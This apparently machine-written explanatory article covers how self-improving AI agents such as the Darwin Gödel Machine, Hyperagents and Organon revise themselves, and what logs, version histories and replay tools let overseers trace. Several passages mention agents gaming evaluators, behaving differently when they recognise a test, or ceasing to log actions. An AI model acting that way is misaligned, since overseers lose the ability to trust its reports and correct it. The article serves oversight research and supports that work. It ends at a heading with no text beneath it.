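# Tracing an AI agent's self-improvement decisions and intervening in them with interpretability tools

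## How AI agents change themselves, and who makes each decision

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act over many steps. It reads files, runs commands, checks the results and continues until it finishes a task or runs out of time. Some agents now also modify themselves. They rewrite their own instructions, add tools, store notes for later runs, edit the code that controls them, and in some experiments write the data that trains their next version. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produced a given output, using either the reasoning text the model writes or the numbers inside the network. Most of its methods deal with one output at a time, but a change in a self-improving agent can result from a series of earlier events. For example, version 40 may have a certain tool because version 12 failed a test, a different model diagnosed that failure,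 and a random draw picked it over thirty others. Anyone who wants to trace or block such a choice first has to know what made it.

### Revisions and retries

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent at time t as a pair (θ, Σ). Here θ is the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Σ is the scaffold, which many engineers call the harness. It consists of the prompts, the memory with its rules for storing and retrieving, the tools, and the control logic that routes and schedules the work or enforces safety limits. The same model can behave quite differently in two scaffolds, because the scaffold determines what input the model receives and which of its outputs count as actions.

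Ren and colleagues define self-improvement as a lasting update based on a signal from the agent's own activity, such as a record of attempts, a critique, a test result or a proposed edit. The update lasts if later runs start from the changed θ or the changed Σ. Each such update is a revision. The definition excludes changes to what they call the execution state, the intermediate plans and short-term working memory that an agent typically discards when a task ends. A coding agent that submits a patch, sees the tests fail and writes a second patch has only retried. If it also saves a note on what went wrong, and the scaffold loads that note at the start of the next task, it has made a revision. A single feature can involve both retries and a revision. If an agent acquires code that makes it attempt every task several times, acquiring the code is a revision and each attempt is a retry.

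Changing an agent's weights requires a learning algorithm, which computes new parameters from training examples, rewards or preferences drawn from the agent's runs. This is slow and costly, affects the model's behaviour broadly, and changes a large array of numbers that people can't read directly. Changing the scaffold means editing text or code. Ren and colleagues describe such edits as typically faster and easier to reverse. People can also read the edited files. The best-known self-improving agents don't change their weights, which makes their revisions easier to trace.

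### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system that several later ones use as their baseline. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Real systems cannot produce such proofs, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change instead and keeps a growing archive of the resulting agents. The archive starts with one coding agent, which has a tool for running shell commands and a file editor that can only view or overwrite whole files. The model inside the agent stays frozen, and every revision changes the Python code around it.

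Each cycle begins with a weighted random draw that picks a parent agent from the archive. An agent's chance of being picked is its weight, w = s × h, divided by the sum of all the weights. The factor s = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) rises with the agent's benchmark score α, and h = 1/(1 + n) falls with n, the number of its children that can still edit code. A childless agent that solves 20% of its tasks has a weight of 0.047. One that solves 50% has a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.05 once it has nine such children. The draw favours strong agents that the search has not yet explored much, but every agent without a perfect score has some chance of being picked.

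Next the loop chooses what the parent will work on. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) describes the rules. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages, the loop randomly picks one of the tasks the parent failed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues in Python projects, it first goes through three goals that the designers wrote by hand. If at least a tenth of the parent's tasks ended in an empty patch, the loop has a one-in-four chance of choosing the goal "solve empty patches". If it doesn't choose that goal, it has a one-in-four chance of choosing one about stochasticity. If it chooses neither and the parent ran out of context on a failed task, it has a one-in-four chance of choosing a goal about context length. Otherwise it picks a failed task, so a parent that qualifies for all three goals gets a failed task about 42%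 of the time.

A separate model then writes the diagnosis. The main text of the DGM paper describes the parent as analysing its own logs, but the appendix shows that o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, does this. For a failed SWE-bench task, o1 receives the parent's source code, the log of the attempt, the issue, the patch, the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. Its instructions are to summarise what happened, list possible improvements, choose one that would help on any repository, and write it up as an issue that a software engineer could implement. The parent agent receives that text and edits its own codebase accordingly. As He notes, the agent that writes the code never sees the failure itself.

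The edited copy is the child, and the evaluator (here a benchmark with automatic tests) tests it on ten tasks. Children that do well enough are tested on 50 more, and on SWE-bench the strongest are tested on 200 in total. A child can enter the archive even if it scores below its parent, as long as it compiles and can still edit code. A low score only lowers its chances later, in the lottery.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is fairer because most of those tasks played no part in selection. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks. The revisions look like ordinary engineering. The agent learned to view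 a range of lines and to replace a single string instead of overwriting the whole file. It also began to make several attempts and let another model choose among them.

How well the gains transfer to other models depends on the benchmark. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the earlier Claude model used in the search, the scaffold evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original scaffold. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot helped far less with other models, raising the score from 32.0% to 33.3% with one and from 35.6% to 36.8% with another.

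### What Hyperagents opens up

In the DGM, a person wrote the diagnosis prompt, and no agent can change it. The prompt refers to GitHub issues and coding tools, so it suits little besides coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the improver inside the program it improves. A hyperagent has a task agent, which solves the problems, and a meta agent, which can revise any code, including its own. The meta agent's initial instruction is a single sentence telling it to modify any part of the codebase. It also receives the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations left.

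The meta agent can edit prompts, output parsing, tools, memory and logging, error handling, control flow, and the number and arrangement of model calls. It cannot edit the evaluator, the task data, the model, the total number of iterations or, except in one side experiment, the random selection of parent agents. These limits are partly for safety, because an agent that could edit its evaluator could raise its score without improving.

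On Polyglot the median hyperagent run went from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, roughly what the DGM achieved with a mechanism made for coding. The clearer difference shows outside coding. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a machine learning paper. The unmodified DGM had a median test score of 0.0 there, a DGM with a diagnosis prompt rewritten by hand for the task reached 0.590, and hyperagents reached 0.710. The gap between those last two is not statistically significant, so the result supports a modest reading, namely that agents can replace this piece of human design without loss. (The starting score of zero also flatters the gain, since the initial agent failed merely by answering in the wrong format.)

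A transfer experiment gives better evidence that the improver itself improved. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from runs on paper review and robotics, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 iterations to produce a grader for Olympiad mathematics. The median gain was 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the initial meta agent. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. These meta agents had written, among other things, a performance tracker and a memory file for themselves. In one memory entry, a meta agent noted that version 66 had begun accepting 94% of papers, attributed this to over-correction in the previous version, and planned stricter criteria for rejection.

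### Five decisions

A cycle of this kind contains five separate self-improvement decisions, and the language model makes only some of them.

| Decision | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| What to work on | Chance draws the parent and usually the failed task, at odds the designers set; o1 then names the weakness | Chance draws the parent; the meta agent names the weakness |
| What evidence to consult | The designers' code: one task's log, patch and tests, plus the agent's source | The meta agent, choosing among earlier agents and results |
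| What to change | o1 proposes; the parent agent writes the code | The meta agent |
| Whether to keep it | The evaluator, under the designers' rule | The evaluator, under the designers' rule |
| What to inherit | The designers' code: the parent's whole codebase | The designers' code, but the codebase now includes notes and trackers that earlier meta agents chose to write |

The DGM chooses which failed task to work on at random, so the model's reasoning and internals can't help explain that choice. The choice of what to change is harder to trace because two models share it. The o1 model sees the failure and summarizes it, and the parent agent writes the code from that summary. Asking the parent agent why a tool exists would therefore at best recover o1's wording. Whether the failure shapes the edit at all is a statistical question, which He tests on the DGM's public logs.

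The decision to keep a revision is also hard to separate from the decision to pass it on. Weak children stay in the archive, so a revision's fate depends on whether the random draw later picks the agent carrying it as a parent. The best SWE-bench agent has two ancestors that scored below their own parents. A rule that discarded every child with a lower score than its parent would have cut off that lineage.

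The designers' rules for these steps strongly affect the outcome. Zhang and colleagues ran a DGM without the archive, in which each working child simply replaces its parent, and it reached 23.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for the full DGM. Always choosing the top scorer as parent gave 39.7%. When the starting agent did all the editing, so that no agent ever revised itself, the result was 39.0%. These runs are expensive and were repeated little on SWE-bench, so the exact gaps deserve some caution. Still, the model was the same in every case, so explaining the final agent by its model alone would miss much of what produced it. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that chooses which agent to expand by how well its descendants have done, not by its own score, and reports better results than the DGM on both benchmarks.

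### Who designs the process of improvement

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, give a more general way to separate the designers' role from the agent's. They distinguish three abilities: assessing one's own capabilities and ways of learning, planning what to learn and how, and reflecting on past learning to learn better. They call the mechanism extrinsic if a fixed loop written by people does these jobs, and intrinsic if the agent does them and can adapt how it does them. They reviewed existing agents and found that these relied mainly on extrinsic mechanisms, a description that fits the DGM well. In the later Hyperagents, the agent does most of the assessment, planning and reflection, while people still control the tests and tasks.

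Self-improving programs have long depended on people. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on a user who judged the results and removed unproductive rules.

Letting an agent make a decision does not automatically make the decision better. In the side experiment on the lottery, hyperagents started with random selection of parents and could rewrite the method. In every run, they arrived at a variant of a textbook formula that balances strong candidates against little-tried ones. Their average test performance was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the designers' formula, but none of the differences was significant. The agent in *Gödel Agent* (2024) can edit the module that performs its self-improvement. In 4% of 100 trials on a mathematics benchmark,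 the agent stopped unexpectedly, typically because it had damaged that module and could no longer revise anything. Performance dropped temporarily in 92% of the trials, though only 14% finished below the starting point.

None of this amounts to runaway self-improvement so far. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. It also concludes that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The Hyperagents runs levelled off within a few hundred iterations. The fixed tasks and tests may be the cause, in which case the decisions people kept for themselves also limited how far the agents could improve.

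### Reading a model's share of the decisions

When the model itself makes a decision, an observer can study the text it writes and the numbers it computes. The easiest of these to read is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. It can mislead, because a model may write down a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. The chain of thought is also separate from any report the model writes for someone else, such as the diagnosis that o1 gives the coding agent.

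Activations are the numbers that a model computes while it processes a text. At each layer, the model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, or vector, h. Activations change with every word, while the model's weights stay the same unless someone trains it further. Activations may also carry information that never appears in the written text.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. Researchers collect activations h from examples with known labels, such as runs in which an agent did or did not cheat on its tests. They then fit a vector w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) gives the probability of cheating, where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain the information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

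Steering tests more directly whether a model uses a direction in its activations. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + cv, where v is the chosen direction and c sets the strength. Researchers often find v by subtracting the average activations on one set of texts from those on a contrasting set. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the direction has some causal influence on it, although a large c can also degrade the output in general.

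Probes and steering require access to a model's internals. The DGM called its models through their providers' interfaces, and Hyperagents also used closed models, so the public record of both systems consists of text, code and scores.

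## What humans would need to see to follow a self-improvement decision

In an invented example, version 7 of a coding agent has to change one line in a long file. Its only editing tool overwrites whole files, so the agent retypes everything, accidentally drops a function and fails the task's tests. Version 8 has a new tool that replaces a single string, very similar to one the Darwin Gödel Machine acquired. Version 7 solved 15 of 50 benchmark tasks and version 8 solves 18 of the same 50, so the self-improvement loop keeps the change. A person who wants to follow this decision might ask for "transparency", but that could mean several quite different things.

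### Four things people call transparency

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses "transparency" as an umbrella term for insight into a model's internal mechanisms, reasons written for users, and support for verification and accountability. For an agent that changes itself, it is more useful to sort transparency by whether it lets an overseer look up what happened, understand why it happened, predict what the agent will do next, or change what it does. Having one of these abilities does not guarantee having the others.

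A version history with every edit and timestamp fully records how version 8 got its tool, but it may not include the reason for adding it. An explanation can also remain after the record supporting it is gone. For example, the agent may leave a note that the old editor damaged files, but if someone has deleted the log of the failed task, nobody can check the note. An overseer who has seen the agent add a tool after 19 of its last 20 failures can predict its next response fairly well without knowing why it prefers adding tools to, for example, improving its instructions. An operator with a backup can restore version 7 without reading any of version 8.

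Understanding how a self-improvement decision is made doesn't guarantee that someone can predict or control it. The DGM's rule for picking a parent is public and exact, but it gives only the probability of each choice. Someone who downloads the experiment's logs can read all of them but can't control the experiment, because it has finished.

A reader can work out from an agent's code what it could do, but needs an execution trace to find out what it did on a particular run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 24 runnable systems for automated research, 83% had public code but only 38% had public execution traces or random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices.

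### Seven questions about one revision

For the editing tool, an overseer should be able to answer the following questions.

| Question | Answer for the editing tool |
|---|---|
| What changed? | The agent added the tool's code, a line in its prompt recommending the tool, and a memory note calling whole-file edits unsafe |
| What evidence prompted it? | The log of the failed task, in which a function disappears when the agent retypes the file |
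| What alternatives did the agent consider? | Comparing the file before and after each write; working on smaller files |
| What effect did it expect? | Fewer patches that damage unrelated code |
| What effect followed? | 18 tasks solved instead of 15, and a count of damaged files before and after |
| What do later versions inherit? | The tool, the prompt line and the memory note |
| Can people undo it? | Yes, by restoring version 7, as long as nothing newer depends on the tool |

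Most of these questions have precedents in the literature. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining an agent's action means explaining why the agent took it at that point, given its memory, its past observations and the other actions open to it, which covers evidence and alternatives. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues for oversight from the formation of a goal to the evaluation of the outcome, which also covers the decision's effect.

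Agents with lasting memory raise questions about what later versions inherit and whether people can undo a change. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such agents, lists six things to establish about anything an agent stores for later use: what permits it to influence an action, which users or tasks may draw on it, whether it can change, where it came from, whether people can roll it back along with the decisions it affected, and whether it serves as evidence, a preference, a skill or something the agent will execute. A lineage of agents adds a difficulty because version 8 passes its memory note to its children, and a child may still act on the note long after another revision has replaced the tool. By version 12, three other tools may call the string replacer, and removing it would break them. A backup of version 7 would not help people find those dependencies.

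The question about the expected effect is an addition to these lists, needed because an overseer can't tell from a higher score whether the tool did what the agent added it for. If the agent had recorded "fewer deleted functions" beforehand, a reviewer could open the newly solved tasks and check whether any involved a long file. If none did, luck explains the three extra tasks better than the tool does.

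The alternatives a model considered are probably the hardest to recover. In the DGM, the logs can preserve the candidates that o1 writes down, but not an option it dismissed without mentioning.

### What makes an answer good enough

A true answer about an agent's self-improvement decision can still be useless, for instance if it arrives a week late. Five criteria seem necessary: the answer must be complete, faithful, timely, legible to a person, and protected from alteration by the agent. Published frameworks cover these criteria unevenly.

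The most concrete proposal is the Minimal Explanation Packet. In Chaduvula and colleagues' version, the packet for an agent's run contains an explanation, its supporting evidence and context, and verification signals, which are the results of checks on the explanation's reliability. The explanation might be a trace that links reasoning steps to actions. The evidence and context include the user's request, tool inputs and outputs, retrieved documents and memory changes. One check is to replay the run and see whether it comes out the same way. Chaduvula and colleagues judge explanations by scope, grounding in observable evidence, faithfulness and auditability. Raza and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with that one, present the packet as an audit record that people compile after the outcome, with a plan summary, tool traces, hashes of the evidence, and measures of policy compliance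 and fairness.

The packet fits self-improvement least well on completeness, because it describes one run, while a revision affects later runs and versions. A packet for the failed task could include the lost function and the agent's plan for a new tool. To show what later versions inherited, someone would have to link it to the packets of every descendant.

Raza and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that reflects the actual computation. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, define it as one that matches the log. If an agent logs a false reason for a decision, an explanation that repeats that reason accurately meets the second definition but not the first. Experiments on chains of thought can test how often written reasons are false.

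Raza and colleagues distinguish what people must specify before deployment, what they monitor during operation and what they reconstruct afterwards. Reviewing a revision has a tighter deadline, because the revision starts to shape descendants as soon as the loop picks an agent that carries it as a parent. The DGM's SWE-bench run averaged about four hours per iteration, so a reviewer who needs a day to read a packet would be about six iterations behind.

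Different readers need different explanations of a self-improvement decision. A developer may want the diff and the raw log, while a manager may want a two-sentence summary. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey, divides explanation for autonomous agents into three phases: generating the explanation, communicating it, and the person's reception of it. The last phase is easy to skip because testing whether people understood requires human subjects.

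The hashes in the packet offer some protection against alteration. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. An auditor can therefore detect an edited log, provided the agent couldn't also replace the stored hash. Self-improving agents need stronger protection than others. The meta agent in Hyperagents is allowed to edit its own memory and logging code, so it could stop recording something without altering any existing log. It is safer for the loop to write its own log somewhere the agent has no permission to write.

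### What the tests of these frameworks found

Raza and colleagues offer no new empirical validation of the packet and leave it to future work. Chaduvula and colleagues ran a test using logs of agents on two benchmarks, one with 50 airline customer-service tasks and one with 33 web tasks. They had GPT-5 judge each run against six rubrics without being given the outcome. On the airline tasks, the clearest sign of failure was that the agent lost track of the current state, such as which booking it was changing. GPT-5 flagged this in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Flagged runs succeeded 37.5% of the time, and unflagged runs 73.5%.

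The samples are small. The published percentages imply 19 failed and 31 successful airline runs (the paper's own overview gives 22 and 28), and only two web tasks succeeded. The experiment shows that one kind of verification signal correlates with failure, but not whether the whole packet helps a person understand a run better or what caused any particular failure. Chaduvula and colleagues also caution that their findings may not carry over to agents with online learning or persistent memory, which are the agents that revise themselves.

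Vineis and colleagues used human raters. Their method breaks the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent's next action treats each requirement as settled, whether the agent's own text supports it, and whether any tool output supports it. Four of the eight combinations of these yes-or-no values count as mismatches, for example when the agent treats a requirement as settled without either kind of support. A language model turns the resulting report into a short narrative.

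Human annotators filled in the same report by hand for 32 logs, and the method reproduced 82% of their entries on average. The same language model reproduced 6% when asked to fill in the whole report at once. When the model explained raw logs directly, humans rated 73% of the narratives positively for completeness, but 46% were unfaithful to the log. In a set of 23 such narratives, a second model acting as judge rated the overall quality of 83% positively, while humans did so for 22%. So a fluent summary of why version 8 has a new tool deserves little trust by itself, and asking another model to check it may not help much.

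All of these logs came from question-answering tasks, and one of the method's rules looks too lenient for self-improvement. It counts a requirement as properly supported even if the only support is the agent's own text. For the editing tool, the agent's note that "the tool leaves the rest of the file intact" would be accepted in place of a test. Someone overseeing revisions would want to require the tool output.

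In *Always-On Agents*, Ding and colleagues describe a small pilot that scores how agents change and recover stored state, and use it to illustrate which necessary fields current memory software doesn't expose. Their reading of 435 works suggests that these gaps exist because research on lasting memory has focused on accumulating and retrieving information, and much less on governing or recovering it.

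### A goal choice that anyone can recompute

The criteria are easier to judge on a case where the right answer is known, such as an agent that chooses what to practise by an explicit formula. Among agents that set their own goals, called autotelic agents, the more robust ones have long favoured goals on which they are making progress, so they don't spend time on goals that are already easy or still hopeless. Robots that chose goals this way learned to use tools within a few dozen hours. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier agents tracked their progress either by stopping regularly to retest every goal or by relying on experts to sort goals into groups.

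The rule works as follows. For each goal g, take the agent's present success rate and subtract its success rate some time ago. The absolute value of the difference is the learning progress, and the agent picks each goal with probability

p(g) = LP(g) / (sum of LP over all goals).

Suppose the agent has two goals. Its success rate has risen from 0.20 to 0.50 on the first, a learning progress of 0.30, and from 0.80 to 0.85 on the second, a learning progress of 0.05. The agent picks the first with probability 0.30/0.35, about 86%, and the second with probability 0.05/0.35, about 14%. Because the rule uses absolute values, the first goal would also get 86% if its success rate had fallen from 0.50 to 0.20, and the agent would go back to practise what it was forgetting. Gaven and colleagues also have their agent pick a goal uniformly at random some of the time, a share that falls from 100% to 20%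 during training. At 20%, the probabilities in this example become about 79% and 21%.

If the success rates are simple averages of logged outcomes, this decision meets nearly every criterion. Anyone with the outcomes, the random share and the seed can recompute the choice before the practice begins, and can see every alternative with its probability. The formula is a faithful explanation because it is the code that makes the choice. The arithmetic is short enough for a person to follow. Only the log of outcomes needs to be protected from the agent.

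Even so, the explanation can describe the rule accurately and still be wrong about whether the agent improved. If each success rate comes from 20 attempts, a rise from 0.80 to 0.85 means 17 successes instead of 16, which could easily be chance.

Simple averages also stop working when there are many goals. Gaven and colleagues trained a small language model to grasp objects and grow plants and animals in a text game with 25,000 goals, most of them impossible. Its 500,000 practice episodes allowed an average of 20 attempts per goal. An agent that used only the logged averages never learned to grow carnivores. Their method, MAGELLAN, replaces the averages with a neural network that reads a goal and estimates the agent's chance of success. It measures learning progress by comparing the network's current estimate with that of an earlier copy. Only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in every category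 without needing experts to group the goals. An agent that used averages over expert-made groups learned even faster, so a legible rule can compete if people group the goals first.

With the network in place, an overseer can still log its estimates and recompute the 86%, but can't see where an estimate of 0.50 comes from. The network generalises from similar goals, so its estimate may rise for a goal that the agent has never tried, and no logged outcome for that goal would explain the rise. The overseer also can't easily tell whether the agent improved or the estimator changed its output, because both are training at once. On goals that neither had practised, the estimates were off by 0.01 for grasping and by 0.30 for growing carnivores. A constant error would cancel in the subtraction, but an error that arose between the two copies would look like progress. An error of 0.30 would equal all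 the progress that the first goal made in the example.

Testing the agent on the goal would expose such an error, but it takes many episodes. To obtain reliable reference values for one experiment, Gaven and colleagues ran 2,048 test episodes for each group of goals after every 1,000 episodes of practice. They also mapped the network's internal representations and found some of the carnivore goals among the impossible ones, probably because the agent had not fully mastered that category. This partly explains some of the wrong estimates, and the outcomes alone would not have revealed it.

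### Whether overseers need access to internals

Zhu and colleagues list the opacity of agents' reasoning among the main risks, because an auditor who can't see how an agent set its priorities can't trace how it reached a conclusion. The further claim that overseers must be able to inspect the model's activations or weights needs several more premises, and someone who thinks records and behavioural tests are enough can dispute each of them.

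The argument starts from the claim that whoever approves a revision is relying on the agent's behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. This is hard to deny when the evidence comes from 50 tasks and the revision may pass to dozens of descendants. The reply is that the risk can be small, as with a string replacer, which is a few dozen lines of code that people can read, test and remove.

The argument also requires that an agent's future behaviour depend on what produced its decision, as well as on the decision itself. Suppose two agents write the same tool, one because whole-file edits delete code and the other because it has learned that the evaluator gives higher scores to short patches. The tool works the same way and gets the same test results whichever agent wrote it, which is a fair point in defence of behavioural testing. But the agents' next revisions may differ, since the second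 agent might start leaving out necessary changes to keep its patches short. The premise is therefore sound for predicting what the agent will do, though of little use for vetting the tool.

Records and tests can sometimes tell the two agents apart. For example, an overseer who suspects that an agent prefers short patches can set a task that needs a long one. One could also argue that a difference that never shows up in behaviour doesn't matter in practice. But the overseer has to suspect the preference first and then have the resources to run enough tests, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Some differences will therefore get past the tests that people actually run.

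Finally, inspecting the internals has to reveal what the tests missed, and this premise has the least support. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to give a complete causal account of a model's computations, and cautions that transparency methods often scale poorly to modern generative models and hence to agents. Some of the causes also lie outside the model, such as the DGM's random draws. *From Models to Systems*, a survey of explainability for agents that use tools, argues that explanations should also cover the tools and how their results influence later behaviour.

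The case for examining an agent's internals therefore depends on whether the agent revises its scaffold or its weights. People can learn most of what they need to know about a scaffold edit from records and tests, though they can learn less about what the agent will choose next. If the agent changes its weights, an overseer without access to internals can judge the change only from the training data and tests.

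## What logs, version histories and code changes show

To trace a scaffold edit, one can start with the files that the self-improvement loop leaves behind. A useful revision record identifies the new version and its parent, and includes the diff (the lines that differ between their codebases), the evidence and diagnosis behind the edit, the test results, and the decision to keep or drop the new version. A lineage is easy to rebuild from such records by looking up the final agent's parent, then that agent's parent, and so on back to the starting agent. Reading the diffs from the starting agent forward shows when each tool or prompt line was added and whether a later revision removed it.

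The Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs cover six runs: the full system, a variant without an archive, and a variant in which the starting agent does all the editing, each on two benchmarks. For every agent in these runs, the logs show its parent, the failed task or general goal that the loop chose, the text of o1's proposal, and the result on each test task. One of the six releases is partial, with only 20 attempts.

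Parent links don't record influences from outside the line of descent. On 14 of the 21 tasks given to Organon, a research agent described below, new programs also borrowed code or ideas from "donor" programs that were not their parents. Such a program has more than one source, and investigators can reconstruct its full ancestry only if the record names the donors.

### Following a single skill

In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*, Hu, Liang and Zhu (2026) kept records for an agent that operates desktop programs using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Its models stay fixed, and it improves by collecting skills, which are written procedures for jobs such as removing an image's background. In each iteration, the agent attempts every task with a frozen copy of the skill library. Another model then reviews the results and proposes creating, editing or deleting skills. The system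 saves each accepted change as a separate commit in Git, a version-control program.

The record shows which task led to a skill, which task prompted each later edit, and exactly which version of the skill the agent retrieved each time. It also includes some of the alternatives, because it keeps proposals that the system blocked, with the reason. A language model summarises each run, but the software log overrides the summary. The system deletes any retrieval that isn't in the log and adds any that the summary omits.

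Over 35 iterations on 26 tasks in the image editor GIMP, 43.3% of retrievals fetched a skill that came from a different task, so checking an edited skill only on its original task would miss much of its use. The system also repeatedly edited a skill for adding a transparency channel, but the task it came from succeeded in only 2 of the 35 iterations. A list of accepted commits would include the edits but not how rarely the task succeeded. The cause may be the fixed models that choose actions and locate buttons on the screen, whose errors better instructions can't necessarily fix, but the records aren't enough to confirm this.

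A retrieval record shows that the agent received a skill but doesn't show whether the agent followed it, so Hu and colleagues say that their records do not support causal attribution. They also ran the agent with a library that stayed empty. The version with skills scored 5.7 to 18.6 percentage points higher on average across four programs, but they ran each condition only once per program. In the word processor LibreOffice Writer, the version with skills led by 11.8 points, but it had already led by 9.1 points while both libraries were empty.

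### Twenty-one runs of Organon

Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, analysed more ambitious revisions. Organon searches for better programs. Worker models write candidates, a fixed evaluator scores them, and the agent chooses which ones to develop further. Between batches, the agent can rewrite almost everything about this search, including how it makes that choice, which candidates it keeps, what it remembers and what it tells the workers. Ahmed and colleagues ran it once on each of 21 tasks, from programming contests to geometry, with at most 100 candidates per run.

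Their records include the agent's complete session, every component it defined along with the diagnosis it wrote at the time, every activation and withdrawal, and the score, parent and survival status of every candidate. They also include the worker sessions, which show, for example, which language model actually wrote a given candidate.

Ahmed and colleagues divide a revision into five stages: the agent diagnoses a problem, defines a component, activates it, uses it in later search and observes the consequences. They count only revisions that the agent activated and used. Some definitions never took effect. On one contest task, the agent noticed before activation that its new code contained an unreachable branch, and replaced it. In several other runs, a rewritten search loop composed the workers' instructions itself and bypassed the component registered for that job, so anyone reading that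 component would have seen instructions that no worker received.

The agent revised itself on every task. It activated between 2 and 22 revisions per run, with a median of 11, and made the first after a median of four candidates. On 14 tasks, at least 70% of the total improvement came after the first revision. Ahmed and colleagues calculate this share as

ρ = (final best score − best score before the first revision) / (final best score − starting score).

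On a contest task about stacking boxes, the starting program scored 9,258.80, the best candidate before the first revision scored 9,303.34, and the final program scored 9,488.82. The share of the total gain that came after the first revision, ρ, is therefore 185.48/230.02, or 81%. But the first revision came after only seven candidates, so most of the search would have followed it even if the revisions had done nothing, and a high ρ is weak evidence by itself that they helped.

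The records are more useful for finding faults in the revisions. On another contest task, where lower scores are better, the agent had installed a new survival rule, which decides which candidates stay available as parents. The agent later saw in the survival records that strong candidates had disappeared while a weak one remained. It concluded that "each cull kept the five WEAKEST alive candidates and dropped the strongest".

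This had not shown up in the task scores because Organon returns the best program it has ever tested, even if that program is no longer in the population. Discarding a strong candidate therefore never lowers the best score. At worst the score stops improving, which could have many causes. After the agent corrected the rule, it revived a discarded candidate, and the final winner descended from it.

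Comparing what a component was supposed to do with what it did also revealed other faults. One run was meant to mix several kinds of edit, but 28 of 32 attempts were instructed to repair. In another, the memory stored the first line of each worker's report, but that line was always the same, so later workers learned nothing from it.

Ahmed and colleagues report an error that the agent never detected. On a task about ordering database columns, a rule for comparing possible speedups had a sign error throughout the run. A complete record makes it possible to find such an error, but someone still has to look for it.

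Ahmed and colleagues say their analysis does not estimate the effect of individual revisions. Each run is a single sequence in which changes accumulate and interact, and several often arrived together. The scores are also noisy. One candidate with a recorded cost of 1.16 million came out between 1.64 and 1.71 million when the agent tested it again. In a run that packed circles into a square, 17 attempts brought almost no progress. The agent then began giving workers the best arrangement found so far as data, and the next batch set a clear record. The timing suggests that this revision helped, but the run was not repeated, and the same revision might have done nothing in a second one.

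### Replaying a run from before a change

Ideally, one would estimate a revision's effect by restoring the agent to its state just before the revision and continuing without it. Most agents can't be restored this way because their state is scattered across prompts, program variables, files and databases, and the log is only a by-product.

Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes ActiveGraph, software that reverses this arrangement. It treats the log as the authoritative record and calculates the agent's state from it, a design that programmers call event sourcing. Every entry, or event, has an identifier, a type, its content, the component that produced it, a timestamp and, where there is one, a pointer to the event that triggered it. If G is the agent's state and e is an event, then

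G after event k = apply(G after event k − 1, e_k).

Anyone who replays the log's events in order from the beginning gets the same state. The agent's rules are also in the log, so a rule change is another event, and an overseer can rebuild the agent as it was just before that change.

Language models complicate replaying an agent's run because the same prompt can produce different answers. ActiveGraph stores every model response with a hash of the full request, and a replay uses the stored response instead of calling the model again. In a strict replay, the software reruns the agent's rules, compares the new events with the recorded ones and stops at the first difference. A successful strict replay proves that the recorded run is reproducible, but not that the model would make the same decision if called again.

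Nakajima's example is an agent that researches three companies for an investor. The run has 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, all of which use stored responses. A reader can follow pointers from a claim, such as a company's 28% revenue growth, to the supporting evidence, the document and the model call that produced it.

The software can also fork a run, copying it up to a chosen event and then continuing differently. If someone forks a 200-step run at step 150, the earlier steps require no new model calls. For a self-improving agent, one branch could adopt a revision while the other continued without it, and the software would list the differences between the results. Organon's records lack this comparison. Nakajima presents this use only as something the design makes possible, and says he neither built nor measured a self-improving agent.

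A single fork would also be weak evidence, because both branches call the model live after the fork and may drift apart by chance. An overseer would need several continuations on each side. Five per side for each of 11 revisions would mean 110 partial runs for one Organon task. ActiveGraph also has no checkpoints yet, so it replays a million-event log in full, and it can't undo what a tool did to the outside world.

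### A revision that removed the evidence

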